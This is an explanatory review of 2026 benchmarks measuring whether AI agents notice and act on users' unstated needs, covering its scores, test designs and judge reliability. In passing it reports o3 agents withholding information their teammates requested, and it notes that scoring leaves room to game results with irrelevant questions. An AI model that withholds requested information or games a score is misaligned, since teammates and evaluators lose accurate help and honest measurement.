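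The pass rates don't show how often agents fail at everyday requests, because the researchers made the tasks harder until a model failed. They then kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, which lowers the scores, and that at least one passed completely, which shows that the tasks were possible.

A question can also leave out most of what someone wants to know. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user in a simulated town who asks "where is Lin Wei?" but may want to know whether she is free to talk. Before answering, the system has a language model guess at such needs and estimate, from 0 to 1, how far a literal answer would fall short. This score limits how many hidden facts the agent may look up. In the main test, the limit was zero for scores below 0.2 and rose in steps to three for scores of 0.6 or more. The question about Lin Wei scored 0.6, which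 allowed three lookups, but the agent stopped after two because it had learned that she was busy.

In June 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for 100 such questions, using GPT-4o-mini. A judge scored how well each answer covered the hidden need, again from 0 to 1. The system averaged 0.804. An agent that could look things up but did not estimate the gap averaged 0.733, and one that could not look anything up averaged 0.223. Looking things up therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and estimating the gap added only about 0.07.

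The estimate helped most with questions about whether someone was available, and it made answers worse for questions about someone's unspoken goal. It also predicted poorly how much lookups would help, since questions with higher gap scores tended to benefit less from them (r = −0.33). A simpler version, which used the score only to limit the number of lookups and made them in a fixed order, scored 0.827, better than the full system.

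### When to offer help

Sometimes a user has a need but makes no request. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such needs in 198 simulated dialogues. In one example, a user has finished the paperwork for an event installation and mentions loading the hatchback after work the next day. A good reply suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. A friendly reply that only wishes the user a safe drive fails.

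The dialogues contain 624 points at which a judge scores the model's reply. Early in a dialogue, the model has to infer a need from one detail. In the middle, it has to combine several details. At the end, after the user has signalled that the task is finished, it has to offer something useful based on an earlier detail. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria for each reply before seeing it, and later acted as the judge.

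Of the 16 models in these tests, from May 2026, Qwen3.5-397B did best at the early points, passing 72.9%, and GPT-5.5 did best at the middle ones, passing 75.4%. GPT-5.5 also did best at the points after the task had ended, but passed only 37.2% of them, and 14 of the models passed fewer than 20%. Kimi-K2.6, which was close to GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics tests, passed 7.4%.

Scores for help after a task had an average correlation of 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, compared with 0.80 for help at early points and 0.86 at middle points. The 0.51 is imprecise because it comes from only 16 models (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.71). Most of the after-task scores were also close to zero, which tends to weaken a correlation. General ability therefore seems to predict this kind of help, but only weakly.

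Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 failures that occurred after a task had ended. In 44% the model made a generic closing remark, and in 45% it repeated work it had already delivered. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge's criteria and had it rewrite its replies, people preferred the new reply in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. The model could therefore write a useful reply once it had the criteria. Some failures may have occurred because models treat a goodbye as the end of the conversation, rather than because they could not identify the need.

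This test scores replies only at points where the researchers planted a need, so it cannot show whether a model would offer help too often. Testing for that also requires moments when nobody wants help. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of more than 500 hours of real computer use by volunteers, most of them students. A model receives the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the person is about to turn to an AI assistant, and for what. For example, it might have to decide whether to step in when a student is switching between an article and an empty spreadsheet.

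In February 2026, the most accurate of six models, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right about the timing 64.4% of the time and about the type of help 36.5% of the time. The reported rates imply that people were about to seek help in half of the test moments, so an agent that always stepped in would have been right about the timing about 50% of the time. They also imply that DeepSeek-V3.2, with a recall of 81.1% and a precision of 60.8%, would have stepped in about 52% of the time when the person was not about to seek help (0.811 × (1/0.608 − 1)).

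| Model | Would step in when the person was about to seek help | Would step in when the person was not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Max | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 97% | 91% |

The last two models stepped in almost regardless of what the person was doing. The problem could be worse in ordinary use, where people need help less than half the time. If they needed it a quarter of the time and the error rates stayed the same, only about 34% of DeepSeek-V3.2's interventions would come when someone needed help. However, Tang and colleagues chose no-help moments that resembled the moments when people needed help, so false alarms might be rarer in practice.

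Models can learn to do better. Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 57.3% to 74.0%, higher than any of the larger models without such training.

### Finding out what is missing

An agent that doesn't know what someone wants can ask, but only while the person is available. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but has never mentioned it. If the assistant doesn't find this out during an earlier task, it may later accept an invitation to a crowded event while the user is away.

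One test has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences in total. The agent first helps each user with an average of 28 everyday tasks, during which it can ask about anything. It then makes decisions without the user, and a program checks whether its first relevant decision fits the hidden preference.

Wu and colleagues tested eight models in May 2026. Without special instructions, the models made the right decision 15.0% to 23.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% to 96.7% when told the relevant preference. The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept only decisions that an agent usually got wrong without knowing the preference. It is more informative that encouraging the models to ask questions helped little. When told to ask one question in every session, seven of the eight did so, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of those seven models' questions matched a hidden preference,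 and no model made the right decision more than 32.1% of the time.

In the earlier calculation about whether to help or ask, robot A already had a specific question for B. These agents had to guess which of a user's many possible preferences would matter later, none of which the current task required. A human assistant might also do badly at this. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can notice visible signs of a need, but it does show that being willing to ask is of limited use to an agent that can't identify what information it lacks.

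Sometimes an agent can find missing information without asking the user for it. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai et al., 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but doesn't know the order number or remember the email address. One agent asked for these sixteen times and never changed the boots. Another used the name and ZIP code to look up the account, found the order there, and then found the right boots.

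Levy and colleagues call the search for the account horizontal proactivity, because the agent could tell from the start that it needed the account. Finding the order and then the boots is vertical proactivity, because the agent could identify each need only after finding something else. To measure both, they used graphs that show which facts a task requires and which of those an agent must find before it can look for others. They took the graphs from existing sets of multi-step questions.

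They then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to choose questions that led to more of the required facts. In September 2026, they reported that the trained model found 89.5% of the facts on MuSiQue, the set with the longest chains, while the same model without the training found 78.3% with the same number of questions. Claude Opus 5, the newest model in any of these tests, had no special training and found 2.9 percentage points more than the trained Qwen3-8B.

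Finding more facts did not lead to detectably better answers on MuSiQue. It seemed to matter more in a simulated shop, where the trained model completed 34% of 25 customer-service tasks under one set of instructions and 32% under another, up from 13% and 12%. GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times larger, completed 17% and 19%. The needs in this study are mostly facts that the agent lacks, so an agent could become much better at finding them without learning to notice that a customer was worried or confused.

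### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

A teammate may also need information it doesn't have. Suppose agent A opens a fridge in a kitchen that agent B cannot enter, and B's part of the task depends on knowing that the fridge is open. If someone asks A what B thinks, A may correctly answer that B thinks the fridge is closed but still never tell B that it is open.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what another agent knows, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act on the answers. They write K<sub>B</sub>(φ) for "B knows that φ". If φ is "the fridge is open", A has to notice that B doesn't know this and make sure B finds out. Some tasks require longer chains, such as K<sub>A</sub>(K<sub>B</sub>(φ)), which means "A knows that B knows that φ".

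Juneja and colleagues built 300 tasks in simulated homes, most of them for two or three agents. Each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. To make sure that agents could handle the physical side of each task, the researchers first gave every agent all the private information and rejected any task that the agents still failed. In the real test, a team succeeded if everything was in the right place at the end. The agents then answered questions about what their teammates knew.

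A language-model agent wrote two sets of tasks, standard and hard, after seeing example tasks for each. Models had failed 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% of those for the hard set. The table gives average success rates over three attempts in May 2026, as percentages. Some attempts by the last three models were missing and counted as failures.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
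|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, while the models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because only the task measure requires success in all three attempts. When the belief questions are held to the same standard, the models succeeded on them for about 16% of hard tasks. If single attempts count for both, the models averaged 5.2% on the tasks and 45.0% on the belief questions, which is still a large gap.

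On the standard tasks, however, average scores for the questions and the tasks were almost equal, and only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini did better on the questions. Every model answered more questions correctly in the hard set, so the questions there seem to have been easier. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and questions. Completing a task also takes many correct steps, so an agent can score lower on tasks without having failed to use what it knew about its teammates.

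The failures are better evidence that agents often don't act on a teammate's need. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team had to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, only one agent knew which table mattered. It first wrote to a teammate it could not reach, then told a reachable teammate something irrelevant.

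A belief question identifies whose knowledge the agent should think about. During the task, the agent has to notice unprompted that a teammate lacks a fact, decide that this matters, and send the fact in time. A model that does well on belief questions may therefore be bad at noticing needs. Failing to notice a need also differs from the failures of the o3 agents that withheld information their teammates had requested, because the teammate in need may not have asked for anything.

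### Who decides what someone needed

When a person doesn't state a need, someone else usually has to decide what it was. For the iPhone tasks, the researchers wrote down the need with help from language models, and two experts had to agree that users would share the expectation. The answer can still be debatable. In the AirPods task, the agent must centre the sound balance to pass. But the user may have shifted the balance because of poor hearing in one ear, and would then want the old setting back afterwards. The agent cannot check this because the test does not let it ask the user anything.

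In the dialogues by Harfi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 decided what the user needed. In one dialogue, the user asks what belongs in a design review package and mentions that some drainage and clash notes are unfinished because the coordinator is away. GPT-5.5 suggested adding a log of the items waiting for the coordinator, but got only partial credit because the criteria also called for attention to schedule risk. Many users might have been satisfied with the log.

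Harfi and colleagues had people score 45 of the replies, and the majority score matched the judge's exactly in 29 cases. But these people used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement does not show that the criteria described real needs. People's preference for replies written to meet the criteria is better evidence, but it shows only that the needs were plausible, not that they were the most important.

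To avoid guessing when people needed help, Tang and colleagues counted a moment as one of need if the person turned to an AI assistant. This measure misses people who struggled alone and includes those who used an assistant out of habit. A model could also be marked wrong for offering help that the person would have welcomed but had not thought to seek.

In the study by Levy and colleagues, two people judged whether each question reached an unstated need, and they agreed on 88% of the questions. When they compared pairs of questions, they agreed on which was better only 68% of the time, little more than chance would predict given how often each rater chose each answer (κ = 0.24). People may therefore find it easier to recognise an unstated need than to decide which one to address first, and scoring against a single correct answer hides their disagreement about which comes first.

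### Whether unwanted help lowers the score

Most of the tests give agents little reason to avoid unneeded advice or questions. In the dialogues, generic offers of help fail, but a model would lose nothing by giving specific advice in every reply, even when there was no need. Wu and colleagues counted how many questions agents asked, but the count did not affect the main score. An assistant could therefore ask an irrelevant personal question in all 28 sessions and still score well, as long as it eventually asked the right questions too.

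The coverage score used by Li and colleagues has a similar weakness, because an answer earns credit for addressing the hidden need regardless of what else it contains. Their system also gets credit for telling a user about Lin Wei's mood, whether or not Lin Wei would want that. In human comparisons, its answers had no significant advantage over those of the agent that did not estimate the gap, and people rated them as less factually accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system says more and that the facts it looked up support less of what it says.

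Levy and colleagues measured whether agents knew when to stop. Before training, Qwen3-8B stopped at only about 15% of the points where it already had all the facts it needed. After training, it stopped at 43% of such points on MuSiQue and 55% on another set of questions, so it still often searched unnecessarily. In the iPhone tasks, some conditions forbid actions, such as deleting certain files, so an agent can fail by doing too much. But only the test based on real computer use directly measured how often a model would interrupt someone who had not sought help, and false alarms were very common in that test.

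### Simulated users and model judges

Because language models can be biased judges of other language models, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K2.6, as well as GPT-5.4, judge the replies in 50 of their dialogues. GPT-5.5 remained the best at offering help after a task, on a score that also counted partial successes. But its lead over the next model fell from 25.5 percentage points with GPT-5.4 as the judge to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. Every model did worst at help after a task under all three judges, so that finding is more reliable than the size of GPT-5.5's lead.

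In the main test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored its own answers. The improvement also appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, so the result is less likely to depend on a model scoring its own answers too highly. But the judge may have scored the system's longer answers higher than people did.

Several of the other tests avoid this problem by using programs to check whether agents put objects in the right place, respected a user's preference or found the required facts. This makes the scoring consistent, but the programs can still be based on a mistaken idea of what someone needed.

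In the study by Wu and colleagues, simulated users always gave a clear answer if a question matched a hidden preference. Real people may be unsure, give different answers on different days, or stop answering an assistant that keeps asking. The shop's customers were also simulated, so the results don't show whether real customers would find the trained agent less tiresome.

Tang and colleagues found a clear difference between real and simulated behaviour. They measured how unevenly people's uses of AI assistants were spread over time with

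B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ),

where μ is the average time between uses and σ is the standard deviation. B is −1 if the intervals are all equal and approaches 1 if short bursts alternate with long gaps. For the volunteers it was 0.787. When a language model decided whether to use an assistant at the same possible moments, B was only 0.166.

Such differences also affect what models learn. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.0% accuracy after training on real examples, but only 62.1% after training on the same number of simulated ones. An agent trained on simulated users may therefore be worse at noticing real people's needs than one trained on real users.
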